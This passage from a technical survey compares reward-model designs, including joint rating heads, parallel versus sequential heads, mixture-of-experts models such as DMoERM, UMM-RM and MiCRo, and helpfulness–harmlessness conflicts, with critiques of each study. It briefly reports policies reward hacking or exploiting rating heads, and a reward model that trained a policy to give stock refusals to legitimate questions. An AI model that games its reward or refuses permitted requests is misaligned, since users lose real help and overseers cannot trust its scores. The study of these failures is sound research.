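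In the main policy test, the reward models were trained on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs and human ratings from HelpSteer2, and the policy's prompts came from a different collection. The backbone and the policy were both 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. PPO ran without a KL penalty, which makes overoptimisation more likely.

With the jointly trained model, the gold reward kept rising under both PPO and best-of-n with up to 405 samples. The text loss of Yang and colleagues, described earlier, did well under PPO, but the gold reward fell under best-of-n. Averaging the scores of separate Bradley-Terry and rating models also worked under PPO, but did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone under best-of-n, apparently because the rating model was weak. The joint model's ordinary head alone worked about as well as both heads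 together, so most of the benefit seems to come through the shared backbone. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral backbone, the ordinary reward model showed no clear overoptimisation either, though the joint model still reached a higher gold reward.

Preference accuracy on unfamiliar data also improved. On HHH-Alignment, the text loss had raised accuracy from 73.4% to just under 80%, and joint training on the same 400,000 pairs plus the added ratings raised it to 83.2%. On pairs from MT-Bench, the joint model reached 73.4%, the same as with the text loss and slightly below a three-model ensemble (73.7%).

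The joint models also had more labels than the ordinary ones, which could explain part of the gain. A smaller experiment rules this out for the rating head. Zhang, Liu and colleagues turned HelpSteer2's own ratings into preference pairs, so joint training used no new annotations, and the rating head's RewardBench score still rose from 51.3 to 56.8 with a 3-billion-parameter backbone. Both scores are close to chance, however. In a larger comparison, an 8-billion-parameter joint model with an ArmoRM-style router matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4 over the four main categories, while using about 20,000 rated examples compared with ArmoRM's 585,000.

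In a separate test on 500 prompts, GPT-4o preferred the answers of a policy trained with the joint model to those of one trained with the ordinary model 71% to 76% of the time. The researchers told GPT-4o to reward detail and reported no correction for length, so longer answers may account for some of these wins. They also tracked five ratings during PPO. With the ordinary reward model, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell, whereas all five rose with the joint model. This fits the idea that ratings discourage shortcuts, but the ratings came from the joint model's own rating head, which the policy may have learned to exploit.

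Adding separate ratings can also make a reward model worse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a rating model on HelpSteer2 alone and tested it on pairs of answers in the same style, where complexity and verbosity should barely differ. The predicted differences in complexity varied more than those in helpfulness (variances of 1.29 and 0.83), so noise in the style ratings could outweigh real differences in quality. Joint training reduced the variance to 0.11 for complexity and 0.62 for helpfulness.

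### One head, two stages or parallel heads

*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to arrange the heads more directly, and it includes policy training. It studies models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o rated each answer from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. It also chose one of five weightings, from helpfulness only to harmlessness only, according to the risk in the query. An answer rated 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness gets 0.8 when the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, but −0.8 when they are 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers repeated the annotation five times and shifted the weights towards the rating on which the five runs agreed more.

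The three reward models use the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen backbone and the same training data. The single model has one head and learns only the weighted score. The sequential model first learns the two ratings. Its backbone and rating heads are then frozen, and a small network learns to turn the two predicted ratings into a final score. The parallel model has three heads, trained together, for the two ratings and the weighted score. The table gives each model's preference accuracy on pairs whose labelled scores differ by at least 2.

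| Arrangement | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | – | – | 79.1% |
| Sequential | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| Parallel | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Wen and colleagues attribute the sequential model's lower accuracy to errors that carry over from the first stage. A simpler explanation is that its final network receives only the two ratings, not the query. An answer rated 2 and −2 must therefore get the same final score whether the question was harmless or dangerous, although the labels differ. In the table, the sequential model predicted the individual ratings nearly as well as the parallel one and fell behind mainly on the weighted score, which fits this explanation. ArmoRM also trains in stages, but its router receives the prompt, so the result doesn't count against that design. The single model receives the query too and still did worst, which suggests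 that learning the separate ratings helped the parallel model.

The researchers then trained a Qwen policy with GRPO against each reward model. With the parallel model, the policy's answers beat the original model's in 62.7% of comparisons for helpfulness and 67.9% for harmlessness on BeaverTails-V, a safety benchmark with images. On another benchmark, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48.8% to 31.7%. On SIUO, where a harmless image and a harmless question become dangerous in combination, the rate of safe answers rose from 38.8% to 63.5%. The sequential model brought only marginal improvements. The single model made the policy worse than before training, because the policy learned to give stock refusals to both dangerous and legitimate questions.

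This is unusually direct evidence that the arrangement of heads can affect a policy, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The figures for the parallel model come from the complete Pragma-VL pipeline, which also trains the policy to recognise risky images before reinforcement learning. Without that earlier training, the rate of safe answers on SIUO was 59.9%, so most of that gain remained. GPT-4o both labelled the reward model's training data and judged the policies, so the evaluation would not reveal any faults in how GPT-4o judges refusals.

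### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

The argument for joint training depends on the objectives mostly agreeing. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied two objectives that often disagree, helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained 54 small scalar reward models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, on an Anthropic dataset that has a separate part for each objective. They trained a third of the models on the helpfulness part, a third on the harmlessness part, and a third on both.

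They conclude that models trained on both parts often do worse than specialists. Their results on XSTest, a set of prompts that sound dangerous but are sometimes harmless, give a different impression. The numbers are averages over the models.

| Training data | Accuracy when the model should refuse | Accuracy when the model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
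| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The harmlessness specialists nearly always scored refusals above answers, and the helpfulness specialists did the reverse, so each did very well on one half of the test and failed the other. The mean of the two columns is about 52% for the harmlessness models, 51% for the helpfulness models and 75% for those trained on both. Training a policy requires a reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt, and only the models trained on both did so to any useful degree.

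The same problem affects Tanwar and Atanasova's measure of behavioural retention, which is the share of cases that the mixed model gets right among those that at least one specialist gets right. The averages were 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. But two specialists with opposite biases will between them get nearly every case right, often for no good reason. Similarly, the harmlessness models scored 74% on a set of misleading answers where the helpfulness models scored 23%, which the researchers read as a sign of robustness. But the harmlessness models scored only 16% to 18%, far below chance, on two subsets of ordinary instruction-following pairs, so they may simply have favoured whichever answer looked less helpful.

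There is better evidence that the mixed models are less accurate than the specialists on held-out data of the same kind as the training set. In the SmolLM2 family, they fell short of the specialists' average by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion. This suggests that a larger backbone has more capacity for both objectives. However, the older GPT-2 models showed no such trend, and results from models this small may not hold for those that developers use.

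Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict inside the networks. In each model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its training objective. About half of these neurons were the same in the helpfulness and harmlessness models, compared with 30% for a random selection. When they switched off the shared neurons in the mixed model, accuracy fell by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

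They then copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model and checked whether the two sets of activations moved its accuracy in the same direction. On a scale from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same), agreement was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with 0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, hardly different from the 0.09 for random neurons. The shared neurons therefore seem to carry conflicting information about when to refuse, but the experiment gives little evidence of a wider conflict.

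All these models had a single reward head. Separate heads for helpfulness and harmlessness would let a router choose between the two scores, but both heads would still use hidden states from the same backbone, so the two objectives could still conflict in how they use the same neurons. Separating the objectives further would require some trained layers for each one.

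## Experts inside one reward model

Designs that give each task or objective its own trained layers differ in how much of the network they duplicate. Some keep a whole reward model for every task, some attach small LoRA matrices to a shared backbone, and others copy only the feed-forward blocks inside one model. All of them add parameters, and most also need more labels or computation, so a rise in accuracy can have causes other than specialisation.

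### Interference between tasks

Shanghaoran Quan made one of the earliest attempts to put experts inside one reward model in *DMoERM* (2024). Quan first tested whether training on several kinds of conversation at once harms a reward model. The preference data were almost entirely in Chinese. The table gives preference accuracy on held-out pairs from three tasks.

| Training data | Roleplay | Chitchat | Text creation |
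|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 56.7% | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Chitchat | 52.4% | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| Text creation | 50.8% | 51.0% | 58.1% |
| All three | 52.0% | 51.5% | 54.8% |

A model trained on roleplay alone got 56.7% of the roleplay pairs right. Adding data from the other two tasks lowered this to 52.0%, even though all the roleplay examples were kept. Accuracy on the other two tasks also fell, by about 3 points each.

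However, all these numbers are close to chance, and on a test set of 500 pairs the standard error of a single accuracy is about 2 points. Other results in the paper suggest much less interference. A single reward model trained on the whole dataset had an overall accuracy of 58.2%, while models trained on one category at a time averaged 58.3% when weighted by category size, so mixing the categories seems to have barely reduced overall accuracy. Tanwar and Atanasova likewise found a loss of only about 1 point from mixing helpfulness and harmlessness in models of 1.7 billion parameters, roughly the size of Quan's.

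### Two layers of experts

DMoERM (double-layer mixture-of-experts reward model) has an outer layer of five complete reward models, one each for text creation, roleplay, chitchat, objective knowledge and subjective knowledge. A small router, trained beforehand on category labels and then frozen, sends each prompt to one of the five. Each model has an inner layer of five or six experts, one per capability.

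Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a bear who befriends a seal. The router should choose the text-creation model, whose five experts cover fit with the request, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic. Each expert is a set of LoRA matrices attached to the text-creation backbone. The backbone processes the prompt and story once with each set, which gives five hidden vectors $z_1, \dots, z_5$. A small network joins the vectors end to end and turns them into one reward:

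$$r = \sigma\big(W_1\, \phi(W_0\,[z_1; \dots; z_5] + b_0) + b_1\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function. ArmoRM can only add up its ratings with weights that depend on the prompt. DMoERM's network works on the hidden vectors themselves, so it can learn, for example, that rich detail is worth little in a story that makes no sense. The final sigmoid keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so DMoERM has the 73% ceiling on predicted preferences that ArmoRM avoids with its trainable scale.

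Choosing a single task model causes problems when a prompt belongs to two categories. If a user asks the policy to play a medieval monk and explain how eclipses work, the prompt is both roleplay and a factual question, but only one model scores the answer. Code, mathematics and translation fall into a leftover category with about 3% of the data. This category has no task model, so the router sends these prompts to one built for something else.

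Training each task model takes three phases:

1. Full fine-tuning adapts a general reward model to the task, using 60% of the task's human preference labels.
2. Each LoRA expert learns to judge one capability. The labels come from Ernie Bot, a commercial language model from Baidu, which compared the two answers in both orders. Quan kept a label only if both comparisons gave the same result.
3. The small network replaces the experts' scoring heads and learns to combine their hidden vectors from the other 40% of the human labels. The backbone and the experts stay frozen.

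An experiment with human annotators motivated the split into capabilities. Annotators who judged five capabilities of a text before giving an overall preference agreed with one another about 5 percentage points more often than annotators who gave only the overall preference. They also worked about 10% more slowly.

On roleplay, accuracy levelled off at 56% in the first phase and reached 68% in the third. The new human labels in the third phase explain little of this rise, because an ordinary reward model trained for the same task scored only 57.6%. The capability experts scored between 80% and 86% in the second phase, but these scores measure agreement with Ernie Bot, and only on pairs where its judgments were consistent.

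### What DMoERM's accuracy cost

DMoERM needs no new prompts or answers, but it adds five or six AI-made labels to each pair, and each label takes two calls to Ernie Bot. The calls cost about $3,000 in total. The paper's claim that DMoERM learns preferences better "without increasing the amount of training data or model parameters" is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

The first phase fine-tunes all the weights of each task model, so the complete system stores five backbones of 1.8 billion parameters each, 9 billion in total, plus 27 LoRA experts. Only one backbone is active for a given prompt, but it processes the answer five or six times, about as often as an ensemble with that many members. Training one task model took about 80 GPU-hours, roughly eight times as many as an ordinary reward model of the same size.

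Quan also ran a fairer comparison, in which every method used the same number of labels. Each DMoERM training pair had one human label and five capability labels, so DMoERM trained on only a sixth of the pairs. This version of DMoERM had no outer layer and used the same five capabilities for every task. The table gives overall accuracy for 1.8-billion-parameter backbones.

| Reward model | Same pairs | Same number of labels |
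|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Best five-member ensemble | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| DMoERM without the outer layer | 67.0% | 64.1% |
| Complete DMoERM | 70.7% | – |

Matching the labels reduced DMoERM's lead over the best ensemble from 4.4 points to 1.5. With matched labels, the lead was 1.7 points for a 7-billion-parameter backbone and 1.4 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DMoERM, since an Ernie Bot label costs much less than a human one. But the ensembles may also have been weaker than necessary, because their members were LoRA models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had found that LoRA ensembles work poorly unless the whole backbone first gets some preference training.

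The outer layer added another 3.7 points, from 67.0% to 70.7%. It also gave each task its own list of capabilities, such as empathy for roleplay and correctness for factual questions, so the gain could come from these better-chosen labels as much as from keeping the tasks apart. A more informative control would train an ordinary backbone with several heads on Ernie Bot's labels, as in the multi-objective models of the previous section. Without it, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the experts and how much from learning Ernie Bot's judgements.

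### DMoERM in policy training

The main policy tests used a 1.8-billion-parameter policy and covered only roleplay, so they involved the roleplay model and its six experts but not the outer router. The gold reward came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model that Quan had fine-tuned on the same task data. Under best-of-n, with up to 60,000 samples, the answers DMoERM selected had a higher gold reward than those selected by a single reward model or any of the ensembles. Beyond about 8,000 samples, or 8 nats, the gold reward for DMoERM stayed level, while the other methods overoptimised to varying degrees. DMoERM also had the highest gold reward over 3,000 steps of PPO.

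Human judgments support these results. Judges compared answers to 100 prompts at three points in each run. At the last point, they preferred answers produced with DMoERM to those produced with the ensembles about 87% of the time under best-of-n and 68% under PPO. In one published example, the prompt requested a brief description of the smell of dim sum drifting out of a box. After PPO with the single reward model, the policy wrote a long paragraph comparing the smell to a shy girl emerging from her shell, while after PPO with DMoERM it wrote two sentences.

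Another PPO test used 7-billion-parameter reward models and policies on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark with a wider range of tasks. With GPT-4 as the judge, DMoERM's win rate over the ensembles rose steadily during training. This test used the version without the outer layer, so no policy was trained with the complete two-layer design, and the only evidence for the router is preference accuracy.

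### Lightweight routers

A machine with little memory can't keep five backbones loaded. In *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*, Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024) tried two ways to reduce the memory that specialised reward models need. They trained models from DeBERTa, a family of small encoders with 70 to 435 million parameters, on five datasets that they treated as separate domains.

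The MoRE design puts the experts inside one model by adding a mixture-of-experts layer between the backbone and the reward head. Two experts are active for each input. Training uses all five datasets together and updates the whole model, as with an ordinary reward model.

The alternative is to train a separate reward model for every domain and have an external router choose one for each prompt. In RODOS, the router and the five reward models are complete networks. ARLISS replaces them with six LoRA adapters on one shared backbone. It first loads the router's adapter to identify the domain, then swaps in that domain's adapter to score the answer.

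Separate models make it easier to add a domain. With RODOS, one pass over the smallest dataset took 235 seconds and one pass of router training took 2,426 seconds, so adding that domain would take about 2,700 seconds per pass. Retraining MoRE on everything took about 5,000 seconds. Most of the time needed to add a domain to RODOS goes to training the router, because it has to learn from all the domains again.

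The gains in accuracy are small. The table compares the designs on the 185-million-parameter backbone and includes the largest dense model for reference. (A dense model is one without separate experts, which uses all its weights for every input.)

| Reward model | Stored parameters (millions) | Average of five datasets | Average without the two uninformative ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, large backbone | 435 | 69.7% | 66.3% |
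| Dense | 185 | 69.5% | 65.8% |
| MoRE | 207 | 69.6% | 66.1% |
| RODOS | 1,110 | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| ARLISS | 197 | 69.8% | 66.4% |

Two of the datasets are uninformative. Every reward model, including the largest, scored about 50% on HellaSwag, where a model has to choose the sensible ending of a passage, and every model scored above 99% on a set of synthetic instructions. Without these two datasets, the gaps are slightly wider. RODOS leads the ordinary model by about 1 point but stores six times as many parameters, and MoRE leads it by 0.3 points.

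Namgoong and colleagues emphasise that MoRE is 52% smaller and ARLISS 55% smaller than the baseline, which is the 435-million-parameter model. The smaller dense model is 57% smaller than that baseline and almost as accurate, so the saving comes from the choice of backbone, not the router. Swapping adapters also slowed ARLISS to 0.19 seconds per input, compared with 0.08 for RODOS and 0.04 for MoRE. Each domain was a whole dataset with its own format and style, so a router can probably tell them apart more easily than the mixed requests of real users. None of these reward models was used to train a policy.

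### Upcycling a reward model and merging it again

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) puts the experts deeper in the network and removes them before policy training begins. The name stands for upcycle-and-merge mixture-of-experts reward model. Fu and Xue first described the method in December 2025 and revised the paper in October 2026.

The process starts with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions. In each layer chosen for upcycling, Fu and Xue copy the feed-forward block eight times. One copy becomes a shared expert, which is active for every token and always has a weight of 0.75. The other seven are routed experts, of which the router selects $m$ for each token, and these divide the remaining 0.25 between them. If $u$ is the input to the layer, $E_0$ the shared expert and $\pi_e$ the router's weights, which add up to 1 over the selected experts, the output is

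$$h = 0.75\, E_0(u) + 0.25 \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top-}m} \pi_e(u)\, E_e(u)$$

For example, with $m = 2$ and router weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the two selected experts contribute 0.15 and 0.10 of the output. All eight experts start out identical, so upcycling leaves the original block's output unchanged, whatever the router does, until preference training makes the experts differ. The shared expert should learn what makes answers good in general, and the routed experts should learn finer distinctions for particular kinds of input.

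After training, the method averages the eight experts' weights in each layer to produce a single ordinary block:

$$\Theta_{\text{merged}} = 0.75\, \Theta_0 + \sum_{e=1}^{7} \bar g_e\, \Theta_e, \qquad \sum_{e=1}^{7} \bar g_e = 0.25$$

As with WARM, averaging the experts is plausible because they all started from the same weights. It should weaken an odd preference that only one expert has. Fu and Xue say they intend this effect but that the method can't guarantee it.

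The merged layers are three quarters shared expert, and each routed expert contributes about 3.6%. The method adjusts the merging weights $\bar g_e$ on 1,000 of the training pairs, for up to 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. If this stage used the Adam optimiser, as the earlier training did, each underlying parameter could move by only about 0.02, leaving the seven merging weights within about 4% of one another. The merge would then average the routed experts almost equally. The merged model also has no router, so it can't apply different experts to a roleplay prompt and a factual one. Any lasting benefit must come from how the experts changed the model's weights during training.

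It's also uncertain how much the experts differ after training. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler reward model with 20 linear experts on a frozen backbone. Without loss terms to keep the experts diverse and balanced, all of them learned nearly the same direction in the hidden space. Removing an expert then changed the model's choice in only 0.02% of the cases where that expert contributed most, compared with 7.9% with the loss terms. The paper also points out that a router's weights show which prompts an expert receives but not how it scores the answers, so an expert that handles most of the cooking questions may still rank answers the same way as all the others.

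### Accuracy against weak baselines

Fu and Xue measured preference accuracy on the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of an Anthropic dataset and on WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to factual questions. For each Anthropic test, they trained the reward models on 10,000 pairs. The merged models in the table had six active routed experts during training.

| Backbone | Test | Dense | Merged |
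|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Harmlessness | 38.6% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Helpfulness | 65.8% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | WebGPT | 57.2% | 58.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Harmlessness | 48.0% | 55.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Helpfulness | 44.6% | 54.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | WebGPT | 50.8% | 57.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Helpfulness | 44.6% | 57.6% |

The merged model is ahead in every row, but four of the seven dense baselines score below 50%. A reward model tested on the same kind of data it was trained on should do better than chance. The Qwen model's 38.6% on harmlessness is about five standard errors below chance on 500 test pairs, and reversing all its choices would give 61.4%, well above the merged model's 50.8%. Something probably went wrong in training or in the data for these baselines, so comparing the merged model with them provides little evidence about the architecture.

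Only the Qwen baselines for helpfulness and WebGPT clearly learned something, and the gains over them are just 1.4 and 1.2 points. On 500 pairs, 1.4 points is seven pairs.

The ensembles are a better baseline. With TinyLlama, ensembles using the mean, minimum and variance-penalty rules scored 55.0%, 54.8% and 54.6% on the helpfulness test. The merged model scored 57.6% with six active experts but only 54.2% with two. Before merging, the model with two active experts had the best harmlessness score, 59.8%, which suggests that merging can remove useful specialisation. With six active experts, however, the merged model was more accurate than the unmerged one on all three tests.

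### UMM-RM in policy training

For the policy experiments, the reward models learned from human preferences in the AlpacaFarm dataset. The gold reward came from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may share some of the proxies' faults. PPO ran for 3,000 steps with a small KL penalty.

With a dense TinyLlama reward model, the gold reward rose early and then collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. The merged models reached a higher gold reward, which also fell after its peak but ended far above the dense model's. Versions trained with four or six active experts resisted overoptimisation better than the version with two, and generally gave a higher gold reward than four-member ensembles or WARM.

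Merging did not always help here either. With four active experts, the merged model reached a high gold reward sooner than the unmerged one and then stayed fairly level. With six, the merged model's gold reward peaked higher but later declined, while the unmerged model's generally kept rising. A developer who can't measure the gold reward, and so doesn't know when to stop, might prefer the unmerged version.

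The shared expert's weight also matters. Fu and Xue compared four values with six active experts. A weight of 0.75 gave the highest peak, but 0.5 gave the highest gold reward at the end of training. At 0.1, where the routed experts dominated the score, the policy showed clear reward hacking. The routed experts still seem to have contributed something useful, because reducing their share to a tenth, with a shared weight of 0.9, gave the lowest final gold reward of the four.

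GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compared answers from the trained policies. The figures are for policies trained with merged TinyLlama reward models.

| Active experts | Opponent | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Policy before PPO | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |
| 6 | PPO with dense reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| 6 | PPO with mean of four models | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| 4 | PPO with mean of four models | 11.8% | 71.1% | 17.1% |
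| 2 | PPO with dense reward model | 28.9% | 44.0% | 27.1% |

The best version won 15 percentage points more often than it lost against the policy trained with the dense reward model. Its margin against the policy before PPO was only 7 points, so PPO brought a modest improvement. The version with six active experts narrowly beat the plain mean ensemble, but the version with four lost to it.

The clearest advantage is speed. The following times are for TinyLlama reward models scoring batches of 32 texts on one GPU.

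| Reward model | Training time | Time per batch | Relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | about 1 hour | 382 ms | 1.00 |
| Unmerged experts | about 1.5 hours | 914 ms | 2.39 |
| Ensemble of four | about 4 hours | 1,544 ms | 4.04 |
| Merged experts | about 2 hours | 382 ms | 1.00 |

The merged model has the same shape as the dense one, so it takes the same time to run. PPO scores so many answers that this speed matters more than an extra hour of training. WARM is also as fast to run as a single model, but it requires training several complete reward models first. All the backbones in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, which the authors name as a limitation.

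### Sparse and dense backbones at equal compute

Many current language models contain mixture-of-experts layers from pretraining, so a developer can get a sparse reward model by choosing one of them as the backbone. There seems to be no published comparison of sparse and dense reward models at equal compute, so it is unclear whether the sparse model would score answers more accurately.

The closest experiments differ in other ways. Fu and Xue's unmerged model took 2.39 times as long to run as the dense one. MoRE and its dense counterpart are similar in size, but MoRE only adds a layer of experts on top of a dense backbone. Ahrabian and colleagues tested 40 backbones, all dense. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, also used only dense backbones, and varied the size of the reward model from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Liu, Wang and colleagues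 (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, compared a dense 27-billion-parameter reward model with larger models, up to a sparse one with 671 billion, to test whether sampling more judgements could replace a larger model. They didn't match the models for compute.

Nvidia has nevertheless used a sparse reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a generative reward model from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for each token. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports using the same Qwen3 model for this purpose.

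A fair test could follow the design of *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (2026), which compares one sparse language model with two dense ones, using the same data, optimiser and number of layers. The sparse model has 21.1 million parameters in total and 14.8 million active per token. One dense model matches the active number, so comparing it with the sparse model shows what the inactive experts add for about the same computation. The other matches the total, which shows how much performance a developer limited mainly by memory would give up by choosing a sparse model. For reward models, the sparse and dense backbones would also need the same pretraining, which rules out most comparisons between publicly available models.

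Pretraining results give only a rough idea of what such a test would find. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) argues that sparse models can outperform dense ones even with the same total parameter count, if they train on enough data. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found a similar dependence on data in very small models. With 10 million active parameters, sparse models did worse than dense ones after 200 million tokens of training but better after 4 billion.

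A reward model doesn't learn language from scratch, so these thresholds don't apply to it directly. But experts that begin as identical copies have to learn their differences from preference data, which is far scarcer. Each of Fu and Xue's Anthropic training sets has 10,000 pairs of texts, with at most 520 tokens per text, for a total of at most about 10 million tokens.

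## Experts learned from disagreement in preference data

DMoERM needed labels for every capability, and ArmoRM needed ratings on named objectives. Ordinary preference datasets have neither, but they do contain disagreement, with some people choosing the answer that others reject. Several recent designs are meant to learn their experts from this disagreement, with each expert representing one group of people or one kind of taste.

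### One score for two groups

Suppose half of the annotators like short bedtime stories and half like long ones. Given a short and a long version of the bear story, 90% of the first group choose the short one and 90% of the second group choose the long one. The dataset doesn't record who belongs to which group, so the short version wins 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model does best by giving both versions the same score. Its average loss is 0.69, compared with 0.33 for a model given each annotator's group. If the first group makes up 70% of annotators, the short version wins 66% of the time and gets the higher score for everyone, including the second group, which usually chooses the long one.

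Pooling also loses information about how strong people's preferences are. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups. The true rewards for short, medium and long summaries are 0, 1 and 4 in the first group, 4, 1 and 0 in the second, and 0, 1 and 0 in the third. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, 1.0 compared with 1.33 for the others, but they win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so a model trained on the comparisons ranks them first. The sigmoid causes this, because increasing a reward gap from 1 to 4 only raises the probability of preferring the higher-reward summary from 73% to 98%.

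The ranking can also depend on which answers the developer sampled. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, however many labels there are. They derive these results for DPO and note that similar results hold for RLHF.

### MiCRo's lower bound

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove a lower bound on the error of a single reward model. They assume that there are $K$ groups and that each one supplies at least a share $\rho$ of the labels for every prompt. Let $\bar p_k(x)$ be group $k$'s probability of preferring the first answer, averaged over the pairs of answers to prompt $x$. Then any single score function $r$ has an expected loss of at least

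$$\mathcal{L}(r) \;\ge\; 2\rho K\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_k\, \bar p_k(x)\big] + H$$

where $H$ is the loss that would remain if the model knew every annotator's group. The further apart the groups' preferences are, the larger the unavoidable error. For the two equal groups above, the variance is 0.16 and the bound is 0.32 + 0.33 = 0.65, slightly below the actual loss of 0.69. The minimum share matters a great deal. If one group supplied only 1% of the labels, the first term would fall to 0.006, so the bound says little about small minorities.

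As stated, the bound can also miss disagreement altogether. If both answers come from the same policy and appear in random order, every group prefers the first answer half the time on average, so the variance is zero. Taking the variance separately for each pair of answers avoids this, and the proof still works.

Because the proof doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula, it applies to any prediction that ignores the annotator's group, including one from a mixture of experts whose router sees only the prompt. Adding experts therefore can't remove this error unless the model also has some information about whose preference it is predicting.

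### Averaging probabilities instead of scores

The experts still have to be different before a router can usefully choose among them. With router weights $g_k(x)$ and a score gap $\Delta_k = r_k(x,y_c) - r_k(x,y_r)$ for each expert, one option is to average the experts' scores and apply the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Shen and colleagues instead convert each expert's gap into a probability first and average the probabilities:

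$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_k g_k(x)\,\Delta_k\Big) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{mixture}} = -\log \sum_k g_k(x)\,\sigma(\Delta_k)$$

The second loss treats each label as coming from one unidentified expert. Suppose two experts have equal weights and gaps of 0.5 and −2.2, so the first slightly favours the chosen answer and the second strongly opposes it. The averaged-score loss pushes both gaps upwards with a gradient of 0.35. The mixture loss pushes the first gap upwards with a gradient of 0.33 and the second with only 0.12. An expert whose scores disagree with a label can therefore stay mostly unchanged while another expert fits that label.

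MiCRo adds 5 or 10 linear heads, the experts, to a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model, along with a small router that weights them based on the prompt. Another loss term pushes the router towards equal weights so that no single expert dominates. In RPR, one of its datasets, the better of two answers depends on a criterion, such as clarity or creativity. Shen and colleagues hid the criterion when training the experts, which left opposite labels for similar answers in the training data.

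The experts learned different preferences. The next table gives the preference accuracy of a single head and three of the ten experts on RPR test pairs for four criteria.

| | Clarity | Scientific rigour | Creativity | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 47.2% | 33.3% | 68.1% | 88.1% |
| Expert 4 | 100.0% | 95.2% | 33.3% | 34.5% |
| Expert 8 | 28.3% | 21.4% | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Expert 9 | 92.5% | 89.3% | 45.8% | 94.1% |

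Most of the ten experts resemble either expert 4 or expert 8, so they learned one broad division between precise and imaginative answers more than ten separate tastes. Picking the best expert for each of the nine criteria gives an average accuracy of 92.1%, which is optimistic because the choice uses the test labels.

### Adapting the router with Hedge

MiCRo's second stage freezes the experts and teaches the router which of them to use. The router now also reads a context $c$, here a sentence stating what the user wants, and trains on 50 labelled pairs for each criterion. For each pair, the Hedge algorithm, a method from online learning, moves weight towards the experts that predicted the label well:

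$$g_k^* \;\propto\; g_k(x,c)\; p_k^{\,1/\tau}$$

where $p_k = \sigma(\Delta_k)$ is the probability that expert $k$ gave to the recorded choice. The router then learns to predict these target weights from the prompt and context. If two experts start with equal weights and give the choice probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, their targets are 0.57 and 0.43 with $\tau = 1$. Shen and colleagues used a $\tau$ of 0.001 or less, which raises the probabilities to the power of 1,000 or more. In practice, this gives almost all the weight to whichever expert was most confident in the right answer.

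The adapted model reached 78.3% on HelpSteer2, compared with 76.3% for a single head. The gain on RPR was larger, but it depended on the data used to train the heads.

| Training data for the heads | Single head | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| Preference-700K | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

The 16-point lead in the first row comes mostly from a poor baseline, since a single head trained on contradictory labels has nothing consistent to learn. The lead was 1 point when the heads were trained on Preference-700K, a large collection of public preference data. MiCRo came close to ArmoRM's 84.0% on the same test with far less annotation.

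### An audit of the experts

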